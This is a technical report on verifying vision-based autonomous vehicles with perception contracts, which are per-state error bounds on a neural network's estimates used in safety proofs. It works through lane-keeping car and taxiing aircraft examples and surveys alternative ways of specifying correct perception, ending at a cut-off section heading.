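# Perception contracts: error bounds in place of a formal definition of correct perception

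## Vision-based steering and what a safety proof has to show

A vision-based control system steers a vehicle using camera images. A neural network turns each image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the centre of the lane, and a control program turns those numbers into a steering angle. Before the vehicle goes into service, engineers would like to prove that it will never leave its lane. Such proofs come from formal verification, which shows that no behaviour of a system's mathematical model violates a precisely stated requirement. Perception contracts bound how far the network's numbers can be from the true values. They offer one way to attempt a safety proof when nobody can formally state what it means for the network to perceive correctly.

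The requirement on the vehicle itself is easy to write down. For a straight road with its centre line at y = 0, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, define the unsafe states with a single inequality, |y| > 0.5W, where y is the car's sideways position and W the width of the lane. In a 4 m lane the car is safe as long as y stays between −2 m and 2 m. (The position is that of the middle of the front axle, so half the car may hang over the line before the inequality counts it as unsafe. A smaller number would fix that.)

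No known inequality expresses "the network sees the lane correctly". A formal version would have to pick out, from all possible pictures, those that show a lane 0.4 m to the left, in sun and at dusk, on fresh asphalt and on worn concrete. The network in the lane-keeping car takes pictures of 512 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or nearly 400,000 numbers per picture, and no known formula over those numbers means "lane, 0.4 m to the left". Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) met the same obstacle with aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. To specify the plausible inputs, they would have had to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

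### Once round the loop

Hsieh and colleagues describe the whole system as four functions that use one another's outputs as inputs. The state x is the true physical situation of the vehicle. For the car, it consists of the position along the road, the sideways position y and the heading θ. The environment parameters e cover everything else that affects the camera image, such as the light, the road surface and the type of lane marking.

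The camera is a function s, which produces an image s(x, e) from the state and the environment. It includes routine processing such as cropping and resizing. The perception module h, meaning the neural network and the code around it, turns the image into an estimate. The controller g turns the estimate into an action, here a steering angle. Finally the dynamics f, a model of how the vehicle moves, give the next state from the present state and the action. Put together, one time step reads

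x′ = f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))).

The new state x′ produces the next image and the cycle repeats, so the system is called a closed loop. The state enters the formula twice, once through the physics, which acts on the car's actual position, and once through the steering angle, which depends on the position implied by the network's output. The controller never receives x or the ground truth, which is the true value of the quantity the perception module is meant to estimate.

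### A car and an aircraft

The first of this report's two example vehicles is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car that keeps its lane using a network called LaneNet. Neven, De Brabandere and colleagues (2018) designed LaneNet with two branches in *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection*. One branch marks the pixels that belong to any lane line, and the other sorts those pixels by line. A separate step then fits a curve through each group. For training, they drew the correct lines through cars that blocked the view and across faded paint, so that the network would learn to predict lines that are not visible in the picture. In the GEM car, further code maps the curves to a view from above and calculates the car's position relative to the lane.

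The second is an aircraft that follows a painted centre line on the ground using TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the right wing and a handwritten controller that steers using the network's output. In later trials on a real airfield at a NASA site in California, a Cessna Caravan steered itself on the ground while its pilots watched (Boeing, 2025), though Boeing's account does not mention TaxiNet. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing demonstrated a machine-learning taxi system in a joint project with the European aviation regulator, which wants to work out what to require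 of safety-related AI.

Both vehicles steer using the same two quantities. Cross-track error is the sideways distance from the centre line, and heading error is the angle between the vehicle's direction and that line. A car 0.4 m left of the centre line that points 3° to the left of the line's direction has a cross-track error of 0.4 m and a heading error of 3°.

With the constants that Hsieh and colleagues give for the GEM car, it is possible to follow this case through one step. The car drives at 2.8 m/s, its axles are 1.75 m apart, and a step lasts 0.1 s. Its controller is the Stanley controller, a standard steering law:

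δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v),

where δ is the steering angle, v the speed and K = 0.45 a constant that sets how strongly the car corrects. (At about 35° the steering reaches its limit.) The inputs d and ψ describe the lane as measured from the car, so their signs are the reverse of the car's own: d = −0.4 m and ψ = −3°. The second term comes to −3.7°, and the wheels turn 6.7° to the right. One step later the car is 0.382 m from the centre line and its heading error is down to 1.9°.

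Suppose the network gets the heading right but estimates that the car is 0.4 m on the wrong side of the line. The two terms then nearly cancel, the wheels turn 0.7° to the left, and the car ends the step 0.418 m out with a heading error of 3.1°. The state, dynamics and controller were the same in both cases.

### Invariants and induction over steps

A safety property states that something bad never happens. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses two such properties from Boeing for the aircraft. The cross-track error must never exceed 8 m, beyond which the plane would be off the taxiway, and the heading error must never exceed 35°, beyond which the plane would be hard to bring back. Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a much tighter requirement, a cross-track error of at most 1.5 m at all times. People can disagree about the right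 limit, but the property can be written in one line whichever limit they choose.

Simulation cannot settle a property like this, because there are infinitely many starting states and a drive has no fixed length. The classical approach is to look for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The vehicle is safe if the invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe one. The proof is by induction: the vehicle starts in the set, and if it is there after some number of steps, it is still there after one more, so it never leaves. The hard part is proving that a single step from any state in the set ends in the set. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) call a set that supports this induction an "inductive invariant".

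The safe set itself is usually not an invariant. A GEM car that is 2 cm inside the lane boundary and points 45° outwards crosses the boundary in the next step, even at full steering lock. An invariant that proves safety has to exclude such states.

A smaller set does work for the car, at least if the controller receives the true cross-track and heading errors. Take all states with y between −1.2 m and 1.2 m and a heading within 15° of the road, which is also where Hsieh and colleagues let the car start. When the estimate is exact, ψ equals −θ, so the heading drops out of the direction in which the front axle moves, and the sideways position after one step is

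y′ = y − 0.1·K·y / √(1 + (K·y/v)²).

Each step reduces the car's distance from the centre line by about 4.5%, so that distance never grows. The heading has to be checked separately, and its worst case is a car at the right-hand edge of the set, pointing 15° to the left. The steering law combines 15° to the right, to correct the heading, with 10.9° to the left, to return to the line. The car therefore steers 4.1° to the right, and its next heading is about 14.3° to the left. Every other state in the set leads to a smaller heading. No step takes the car out of the set, and the edge of the set is 0.8 m inside the lane boundary, so the car is safe on a drive of any length.

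That proof depends on the equality ψ = −θ. When the network supplies ψ, the heading no longer cancels, and the calculation cannot continue without some information about h(s(x, e)).

### Replacing a component by a larger set

Proofs about real machines usually use over-approximation, which replaces an exact model of a component with a set that contains all its behaviours and possibly more. If the enlarged system is safe, so is the real one, because the proof covers everything the real one can do. The converse does not hold, because the enlarged system may reach an unsafe state by a route that the real one can never take. Astorga and colleagues give the example of a car that skids. Their model lets the car slip by any amount up to some limit at every step, instead of representing how wet the road is.

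The same move can cover infinitely many states at once. Katz and colleagues divide the states of a taxiing aircraft into small rectangular cells and compute, for each cell, a box that contains every possible next state. Their plane rolls at 5 m/s, has 5 m between its front and back wheels, and steers by φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the cross-track position in metres and the steering angle φ and heading θ are in degrees. If the controller has the true values, the steering angle lies between −2.5° and −1.9° in the cell where p is between 2.0 and 2.2 m and θ is between 1° and 2°. Combining the largest heading with the largest steering angle, and the smallest with the smallest, puts the heading after a 0.1 s step between 0.75° and 1.81°. The plane can actually only reach headings between 0.79° and 1.76°, because the largest heading and the largest steering angle never occur together. This overestimate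 is small, but it builds up because each further step starts from the previous step's box.

### Why the camera is the hard part

The dynamics of the GEM car take up three lines of trigonometry, and its controller is a short program with a few branches. Tools for analysing both have existed for decades; CBMC, for instance, checks C code directly. A neural network controller can also be analysed if its input is a handful of numbers, such as position and speed. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several tools that do this (Verisig, POLAR, ReachNN) by propagating a whole set of states through the controller and the dynamics, step by step.

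None of them applies directly when the input is an image, because every component in the loop has to be open to analysis and no equation leads from a physical state to an image. Hsieh and colleagues write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the camera function s, because the environment parameters may not all be known, they may change during a drive, and their effect on the image is unknown. Geng and colleagues add that even with an equation, over-approximation error would accumulate across tens of thousands of pixels.

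A verifier can in principle analyze the perception module's code and weights, but a theorem about h has to begin "for every image in the following set", and only the camera determines that set. Allowing every conceivable image would be a valid over-approximation but useless, since the estimate could then be almost anything and no steering law is safe against that. The problem is still mostly open. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, contrast the mature methods for classical control with the vision-based case, where a proof holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the camera model is accurate.

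### Proving one half on an assumption about the other

In assume-guarantee reasoning, one proves part of a system safe under an assumption about the rest, and checks that assumption separately. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps it 5 below the limit will never speed. Because this reasoning uses only the error bound, it holds however the speedometer works, and the speedometer can be tested without considering who is driving.

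The lane-keeping proof above still holds under an assumption of this sort. Suppose errors in the estimate never shift the steering angle by more than 4° from the angle the true values would give. In the worst case for the heading, the wheels had 4.1° of right turn to spare, so the heading still does not grow past 15°. At the edge of the set, 1.2 m out, the front axle was moving back towards the line at an angle of 10.9°, so 4° of error does not turn it outwards. The set is therefore still an invariant, and the argument does not involve the camera images. The estimate on the wrong side of the line, which shifted the steering by 7.4°, would violate the assumption.

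Astorga and colleagues divide the proof into two tasks. The first is to show that the vehicle stays safe as long as perception errors stay within the assumed bounds, which standard tools can do. The second is to show that the real camera and network keep their errors within those bounds. They write that this second task has no formal proof because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which ground truth. They propose extensive testing instead, using images from the field and synthetic images that probe rare events.

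## Attempts to define correct detection formally

Other researchers share Astorga and colleagues' view that nobody can state formally which images go with which ground truth. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to prove about neural networks. They judged a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a network that mimics human perception. Several groups have looked for ways around this difficulty.

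### Why nobody has the formula

A specification of perception has to relate images to the true situation, and most programs need nothing of the kind. To specify a sorting program, one writes a condition on the input and a condition linking input and output: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Anyone can check this by looking at the two lists. If a lane-keeping network outputs 0.4 m, neither the output nor the pixels settle whether 0.4 m is right. That depends on where the car was when the camera took the picture. In the notation of the previous section, with camera function s and perception module h, the requirement would read

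for all states x and all environment parameters e: |h(s(x, e)) − t(x)| ≤ ε,

where t(x) is the true distance and ε a small tolerance. The formula is short, and everything in it has a known definition except s.

Defining s would mean describing the whole visible world. The picture depends on the angle of the sun, wet patches, tar seams that look like lane lines, the shadow of a passing lorry and dirt on the lens. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone could list the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong between a light source and a vision algorithm, has 1,470 entries. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, kept 954 of them as relevant to changes in a single image. Even a single entry, such as a camera out of focus, covers a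 continuous range of pictures.

Machine learning usually specifies the relation through labelled examples, which give the right answer only for the pictures in the dataset. The lane-keeping network's input format allows about 10^947,000 different pictures, if each colour value has 256 levels. Nearly all of those are noise that no camera will record, but the realistic ones still far outnumber any dataset. A specification must also cover the pictures without labels. A trained network is one way of extending the relation to them, but using a second network as the specification for the first would raise the question of whether the second is right. Hu and colleagues describe the same circularity in engineering, where people turn to machine learning for vision because they cannot state clear requirements.

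None of this rules out a formula. One exists in a driving simulator, because the rendering code is the function s, but nobody has one for real cameras, and more labelled pictures will not produce it.

### Specifying the vehicle instead of the network

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry reply to the problem by changing it. They consider a formal specification of the network unnecessary and propose to specify the behaviour of the whole system. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the 2018 survey writes the rule as

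G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

G means "at all times", so the rule requires the vehicle's distance to any object to stay above a safe minimum Δ whenever the vehicle is moving, and it does not refer to images.

Even at this level, researchers choose different rules. Besides the 1.5 m and 8 m limits on the taxiing aircraft's cross-track error, another study uses 10 m, so a plane 5 m from the centre line is safe under the 8 m and 10 m limits but violates the 1.5 m limit. A drawing of the taxiway and the plane's dimensions would help a lot in choosing between them.

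Proving the rule raises a harder problem. Seshia and colleagues concede that large systems need modular proofs, which normally require a specification for each part. Their earlier method works back from the braking rule to a region of the network's inputs where failures would matter. Testers can then search that region for counterexamples, but, as Seshia and colleagues say, the method does not specify the network. The 2016 paper also suggests mining a "likely specification" from the network's observed behaviour. That would help with testing, but a mined rule has the same gap as a labelled dataset, because the network may not follow it on inputs that nobody observed.

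### Local robustness

The most heavily studied substitute is local robustness. For a given image I, it requires that

for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < β: h(I + δ) ≈ h(I),

where δ is a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ measures its size and β is a small limit. Tools can prove this for some actual networks. Such a proof excludes adversarial examples near I, which are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that nevertheless alter the output.

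The formula does not include the ground truth, so a network that always outputs 0 m and 0° satisfies it at every image and for every β. If the GEM car of the previous section uses that network and starts 0.4 m left of the centre line, pointing 3° to the left, the controller keeps the wheels straight and the car crosses the lane boundary after about 11 seconds. More realistically, a network that mistakes a tar seam for a lane line in one image may do so in all the slightly altered versions too, and the robustness proof then holds even though the detection is wrong.

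Seshia and colleagues write a stricter version of the formula with a set of forbidden outputs. The set can contain every label except the correct one, in which case a network that mislabels I fails even at δ = 0. But someone has to supply the correct label, so the property covers only small neighbourhoods around labelled pictures. A dusk picture of a lane falls outside the neighbourhood of a labelled noon picture of the same lane, because nearly every pixel changes by more than such a small β.

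The requirement still fails when it is extended to all pictures. This version, called global robustness, requires similar outputs for any two pictures closer together than β. For a classifier, "similar" means the same label. A chain of small changes can link any picture to any other, and the label must stay the same at each step, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label meets the requirement. Faded road markings show the same problem on a smaller scale. As the paint wears away, the picture of a road with a line becomes closer to the picture of a road without one. At some point the two differ by less than β, although the correct outputs still differ.

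Seshia and colleagues object to these pixel-based properties for a different reason. They argue that some misclassifications matter more than others, and that it is often unclear how an attack on the network affects the system around it. They propose measuring closeness in the scene instead of in the pixels. Their "semantic robustness" requires similar outputs whenever two scenes are similar, so the noon and dusk pictures would count as close. The network that always outputs zero still satisfies this definition. Using it also requires a function that turns a description of a scene into a picture. This is the same missing camera function, which some researchers approximate with a trained image generator.

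### Consistency over time

Other researchers check a network's outputs against one another, without using the images. They use temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" for statements about sequences. Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic in 2018. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues suggested using it to state what a perception system should do. Its formulas describe the objects a network reports in successive video frames, including their classes and confidence scores. They cannot express that two objects overlap or that one hides the other. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues added spatial operators and called the result Spatio-Temporal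 Perception Logic.

One of their requirements is that a new object receives a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. Without the timing details, the second half reads

□ ∀Id₁@x. □ ∀Id₂. (Id₂ = Id₁ ⇒ C(Id₂) = C(Id₁)).

The box means "always", @x records the frame in which the object Id₁ was seen, and C is its class. They applied the full requirement to a detection network's output on six frames, spanning 0.2 seconds, from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The network classifies object number 2 as a cyclist in the first two frames, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth. This violates the requirement, and shows that something is wrong without the need for a labelled picture.

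The method can also check human labels. One formula requires that if a confidently detected object disappears anywhere but at the edge of the image, another object must be in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used it to find inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 KITTI recordings. So even at the finitely many points where labels are supposed to establish the truth, they are not always reliable, at least for partly hidden objects.

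Such checks cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. The formulas begin "for every object", meaning every reported object, so an unreported pedestrian makes none of them false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for most of their examples: "Object detector always detects objects." Their rule for missed cars requires that an approaching car close ahead was also present in the previous frame. It exposed a car missing from one frame of a public dataset, but only because the car appeared in the next. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, its output can be identical to its output on an empty road, and no formula over the outputs alone can distinguish the two. The logic also accepts ground truth as an input, which would solve this, but then the check covers only labelled recordings.

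Objects that fit no category cause a different problem. Suppose a mattress lies in the road and the network has classes only for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Labeling the mattress a car throughout satisfies the requirement on classes, while leaving it unclassified violates the requirement after one second, even though "unknown obstacle" would be the better answer.

This research most often starts from the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, several sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software failed to settle on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. The requirement on stable classes would have flagged the changing classifications. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where some of the logic's developers work, says instead that the software classified the pedestrian as a "false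 positive" and decided not to stop. If so, a rule about changing classes would not have been enough, and the requirement would also have had to specify which detections the car may ignore.

### Human sight as the standard

Hu and colleagues use human judgment as their standard, so a change to a picture that does not affect a person's answer should not affect the network's either. They measure the change with an established formula for perceived image quality, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to nearly 1. Then they find out how much change people tolerate.

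About 2,000 participants on a crowdsourcing platform looked at pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and brightness. For each alteration, the tolerated range ends where human accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. For frost on ImageNet photographs, that point was 0.84.

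The network must therefore be at least as accurate on pictures altered within the tolerated range as on the originals. It must also keep its answers as consistently across that range as it does under barely visible changes. This second requirement needs no labels because it applies whether or not the answers are correct. A program can check both requirements. None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

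That result sounds worse than it is, since ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on about 99.1% of the noisy versions, compared with 99.5% of the originals. The test adds a sampling margin to the measured drop, so even a network with no drop would usually fail.

The more serious limitation is that both requirements only compare a network's answers on altered pictures with its answers on the originals. In the researchers' worked example, ResNet50 gets one picture in three right both before and after a change of brightness, and it meets the accuracy requirement. A network that answers "car" to everything meets the consistency requirement. The thresholds are also specific to one task and one kind of picture. On the small, blurry pictures of another collection, CIFAR-10, the tolerated range for frost ended at 0.61 instead of 0.84.

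The approach also shows promise for half-hidden pedestrians. None of the eight alterations hides a pedestrian behind another object, but a similar experiment could hide pedestrians by degrees and record when people begin to miss them. The result would give a numerical answer to a question that Hekmatnejad and colleagues say car makers and their suppliers need to settle, which is whether a classifier should recognise everything within range of the lidar (the car's laser scanner) or only objects above a certain size in pixels. The number would still be a standard for blame more than for safety, because a pedestrian whom most people would overlook is in just as much danger from the car.

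### Overlap and recall

In practice, engineers mostly grade detectors with scores. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the box the network draws around an object and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both scores have exact definitions and need labelled data.

Overlap does not depend on the direction of an error. Suppose a car seen from above is 4.5 m long, and its estimated box is the right size but 0.9 m off along the road. The boxes share 3.6 m of length and together cover 5.4 m, so the overlap is 0.67. The overlap is the same whether the network places the car too near, which makes the vehicle behind brake early, or too far away, which makes it brake late.

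Recall doesn't depend on the order of the misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead and a tracker, a program that links detections from frame to frame. After nine consecutive misses the tracker loses the car, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector misses the stopped car in 14 of 1,000 frames, recall is 98.6% whatever the order. The tracker keeps following the car if the misses are scattered, but the vehicle hits it if they are consecutive.

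Neither score includes delay. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 2.8 m in 0.2 seconds, so a box that fitted the image perfectly may be well out of date when the brakes receive it. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) models the safety of robots that work beside people using recall, overlap and delay together. Other researchers weight objects by the danger they pose, as in risk-ranked recall, a "collision safety metric" that *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) cites. These scores are better for a safety engineer, but judging how dangerous a miss is requires knowing what the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, would have done with the detection. The score then depends on the rest of the vehicle as well as on the network.

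### Quantities with a measurable truth

Some of these difficulties do not arise for the lane-keeping car and the taxiing aircraft, because the distance to a centre line has a true value that does not depend on how anyone interprets an image. Surveyors can fix the line's position, and a precise positioning system can measure the vehicle's distance from it, even if the paint has worn off completely. Subtracting the true distance from the network's estimate gives an error in metres, so a bound on that error can replace a definition of correct perception.

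Even when the true position can be measured, the picture may not contain enough information to determine it. Suppose the paint has worn off and the road looks exactly the same from 0.4 m left of the centre line as from 0.4 m right of it. However the network is trained, it receives the same picture in both positions and has to give the same estimate, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 m in at least one of them.

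Whether the half-hidden pedestrian is standing behind the van is a question of fact, but how much of a person must be visible before a miss counts as an error is a convention. The mattress has no correct class in a system whose only classes are cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Sometimes the class doesn't matter. The braking rule of Seshia and colleagues depends on the distance to the nearest object, which can be measured for a mattress as well as for a car.

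### What published proofs assume about perception

Safety proofs often omit what they require of the sensors and networks they depend on, according to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025). The paper reviews 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime monitoring of machines such as vehicles and robots, and extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from them. A proof about a model carries over to the real machine only if the proof's assumptions hold for that machine, so readers cannot tell when a proof applies if an assumption is left unstated.

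Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels, and their share was smaller for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave the connection between reliable perception and safety implicit. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because they sorted the assumptions by hand and warn that their broad category for modelling abstractions may include some about perception. Page limits may also explain some of the omissions.

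Li and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and Ozay (2021) as an example of an explicit assumption. The proof holds as long as no more than k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. For the stopped car ahead, setting k to 13 and m to 14 would rule out the run of misses that ends in a crash, which an average recall figure cannot do. Li and colleagues want authors to routinely state such conditions, including bounds on sensor noise, limits on delay and minimum detection rates for the objects that matter most. They also ask authors to report how the guarantee changes when the conditions become tighter or looser.

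## What a perception contract is and what it proves

A perception contract limits how wrong the measurements may be, with a separate limit for each true state of the vehicle, whereas Yang and Ozay's condition limits how many measurements may go missing.

Formally, a contract is a function M that assigns to every state x a set M(x) of estimates. It belongs to a particular invariant I and a particular range E of environment parameters. With camera s, perception module h, controller g and dynamics f as before, M has to meet two conditions:

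Conformance: for all x in I and all e in E, h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x).

Invariant preservation: for all x in I and all z in M(x), f(x, g(z)) ∈ I.

Conformance requires the camera and the network to produce an estimate in M(x), whatever the light or the road surface. Invariant preservation concerns the controller and the physics, and its formula contains no image. If the vehicle is in I, the estimate is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is in I by invariant preservation. The same argument applies to every later step, so the vehicle never leaves I. The light may change between steps, provided it stays within E.

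Each condition is easy to meet on its own. If M(x) contains all possible estimates, every network conforms, but no steering law preserves the invariant. If M(x) contains only the true value, a sound controller preserves the invariant, but no real network conforms. It is harder to find a set that contains the network's estimates and is still small enough for the controller to preserve the invariant.

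### How much error a controller tolerates

A car with a single state variable shows how large M(x) can be. Let y be its offset from the centre line in metres, positive to the left. At every step the controller removes a fifth of the estimated offset. If the estimate is y + e (in this example e is the perception error, not the environment parameters), the next offset is

y′ = y − 0.2(y + e) = 0.8y − 0.2e.

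Take |y| ≤ 1.2 as the invariant. The next offset lies between −1.2 m and 1.2 m exactly when

4y − 6 ≤ e ≤ 4y + 6.

At the centre, the error may be up to 6 m in either direction, which is more than the width of the GEM car's lane. At the left-hand edge, y = 1.2, it may range from −1.2 m to 10.8 m. An error below −1.2 m would put the estimate on the wrong side of the line, and the controller would steer outwards. Positive errors only bring the car back faster, up to an error of 10.8 m, which takes it across the whole set to the opposite edge in one step.

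An engineer could use a single error bound for all states of 1.2 m, the largest symmetric bound that works everywhere. This is also a valid contract, but it would reject a network for overestimating the offset by 2 m at the left-hand edge, a harmless error. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, treat the uniform bound as a special case of a perception contract and consider it too restrictive when the environment varies a lot.

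The tolerance also depends on the controller. If the controller removes half the estimated offset instead of a fifth, the permissible error at the centre shrinks from 6 m to 2.4 m, and the permissible range at the left-hand edge becomes −1.2 m to 3.6 m. The same network could therefore satisfy the contract for the controller that removes a fifth and violate the contract for the one that removes half. The controller that removes a fifth tolerates larger errors but returns to the line more slowly.

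None of these figures relies on errors averaging out. If the network errs by −1.2 m at every step, a car at the left-hand edge stays there rather than crossing it. The 14 consecutive misses that undermine a safety argument based on average recall would not undermine one based on a contract, because the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every step.

Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern for the GEM car, which also has a heading. An invariant that keeps the car in its lane allows large errors when the car is in the middle and aligned with the road, but only much smaller ones when it is near the edge or pointing away from the centre.

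### Where the definition came from

Hsieh and colleagues stated both conditions separately in 2022, before the two-part definition appeared, and then built functions that satisfy only invariant preservation. For each region of states, their method fits a linear function to the network's estimates and surrounds the fitted value with the largest circle that excludes every estimate that could break the invariant. Because the safety requirement fixes the size of the circle, some real estimates may fall outside it, and they note in a footnote that the constructed M "cannot be guaranteed" to cover them all. They therefore call it an approximate abstraction of perception and measure its conformance rate, the share of sampled estimates that fall inside the circle.

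The term "perception contract" was in use later that year, when Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, applied the idea to drones that estimate their positions relative to one another from camera images. Their controller rounds each distance to the nearest value in a fixed series, on a logarithmic scale. The contract requires the estimate to round to the same value as the true distance. If the series were 1, 2, 4 and 8 m, a true distance of 8 m would permit estimates between 5.7 m and 11.3 m, and a true distance of 1 m only those between 0.7 m and 1.4 m. As long as the contract holds, perception errors have no effect on the controller's output at all. The uneven spacing suits the vision system, whose errors shrink as the drones approach each other. So here the designers shaped the controller around the errors. (The guarantee needs the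 true distances to sit on the values in the series. A true distance near a rounding boundary would leave almost no room for error.)

Astorga and colleagues define a perception contract as a logical formula about pairs of a true value and an estimate, where every pair that satisfies the formula must lead to an action that keeps the invariant. Whether the vehicle and its network conform to the contract is a separate question. Astorga and colleagues write that the 2022 abstractions "are not perception contracts", because circles are too simple to include all the safe estimates in the training data. That seems stricter than their own definition, which does not mention training data, although they do require their learning algorithm to cover it.

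Soon afterwards, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined conformance and safety in one definition in *Refining Perception Contracts*. They call the safety half "correctness" and state it more broadly, requiring that the vehicle satisfy its requirement at all times when M replaces the real perception system. This suits one of their case studies, an aircraft that descends to a runway from 2,300 m away and does not stay in any small fixed region on the way. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) give the step-by-step version used here, with an invariant as the requirement, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. A draft of that paper posted online in 2024 has the same definition.

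The broader version raises a worry about circularity. Conformance has to hold in every state the real aircraft can reach, but those states depend on how its perception behaves, which is what the contract is supposed to describe. Li and colleagues answer that a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start from, and that the resulting contract can then prove a much stronger requirement. The worry does not arise with an invariant, because the network only has to conform throughout I. The two conditions together prevent a vehicle that starts in I from leaving it.

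### The safety theorem and its four premises

The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues is that, under four premises, a vehicle is safe with its real camera and real network. The premises differ greatly in how well they are established. In the theorem, "environment" means everything outside the control program, including the vehicle's own mechanics.

| Premise | What it requires | Standing in the lane-keeping study |
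|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The environment model can match every move of the real environment | Assumed |
| Invariant under perfect perception | With true values as input, the modelled system stays in an invariant that contains no unsafe state | Proved for the model |
| Invariant preservation | Every estimate within the contract leads to an action that keeps the invariant | Proved by a solver, with exceptions |
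| Conformance | The real module's estimates satisfy the contract in every reachable state | Tested on samples |

The simulation premise requires a pairing of real states with model states in which paired states agree on the true values that the network is meant to estimate. Every real starting state must be paired with a model starting state. Whenever the real environment moves from one state to another, the model must be able to move from the paired state to one paired with the new real state. A model can meet these conditions by allowing a wide range of moves, like the one that lets a car skid by any amount up to a limit.

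At constant speed, the lane-keeping model is a set of textbook equations that give exactly one next state for each steering angle. A real car whose tyres slip by a millimetre no longer matches it, so the premise, read strictly, fails for any physical car. Allowing for such deviations in the model would fix this but reduce the perception error that can be tolerated. If the one-variable car may also slip sideways by 5 cm per step, the permissible underestimate at the edge falls from 1.2 m to 0.95 m.

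Control engineers have known for decades how to prove invariants under perfect perception, but such a proof does not by itself cover a system with imperfect sensors. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple example. A heater's controller keeps the temperature between 30 and 40 degrees as long as it reads the temperature exactly. If readings may be off by 3 degrees, the temperature can reach 43. The paper changes the controller to suit a given error, whereas work on perception contracts usually keeps the controller and determines which errors it can tolerate.

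To check that a contract preserves the invariant, Astorga and colleagues use an optimisation program that searches for a pair within the contract that breaks the invariant. Because the program approximates sines and cosines, it sometimes reports a pair that the contract already excludes. When it finds only such false alarms, they accept the contract, though they acknowledge that they have technically not proved it safe. A more exact solver could provide the missing proof.

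Conformance is a claim about every image the camera might take, and no solver can prove it. It can also fail in practice. Miao and colleagues tested a method that corrects perception errors and provably works if the perception module conforms to the contract. In simulated driving, the method prevented failure in 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a collision or a lane departure without it. The logs of the other 12 showed that the module had not always conformed.

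Given the four premises, the proof shows by induction that after any number of steps, the real state has a partner in the model that lies in the invariant. This is true at the start because every real starting state has a partner and the invariant contains all the model's starting states. Suppose it is true after some number of steps. The camera takes a picture and the network produces an estimate. By conformance, the true value and the estimate together satisfy the contract. By invariant preservation, the action that the controller computes from this estimate keeps the partner within the invariant. The invariant covers combinations of state and steering angle, so it can exclude a car at the lane's edge with its wheels turned outwards before the car has moved. When the real vehicle moves, the model has a matching move by simulation, and that move ends in the invariant. The new real state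 therefore has a partner in the invariant. Since partners share the same true values and the safety property refers only to those and to the control program's own state, the real vehicle is safe.

This argument never uses the controller's response to exact values. It takes from the proof under perfect perception only that the invariant contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state and is preserved by every move of the environment model. The perfect-perception case matters for a more practical reason, which is that if the controller leaves the invariant even when it receives exact values, a more accurate network will not help, and the engineers should look at the controller first.

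### Ground truth as a ghost variable

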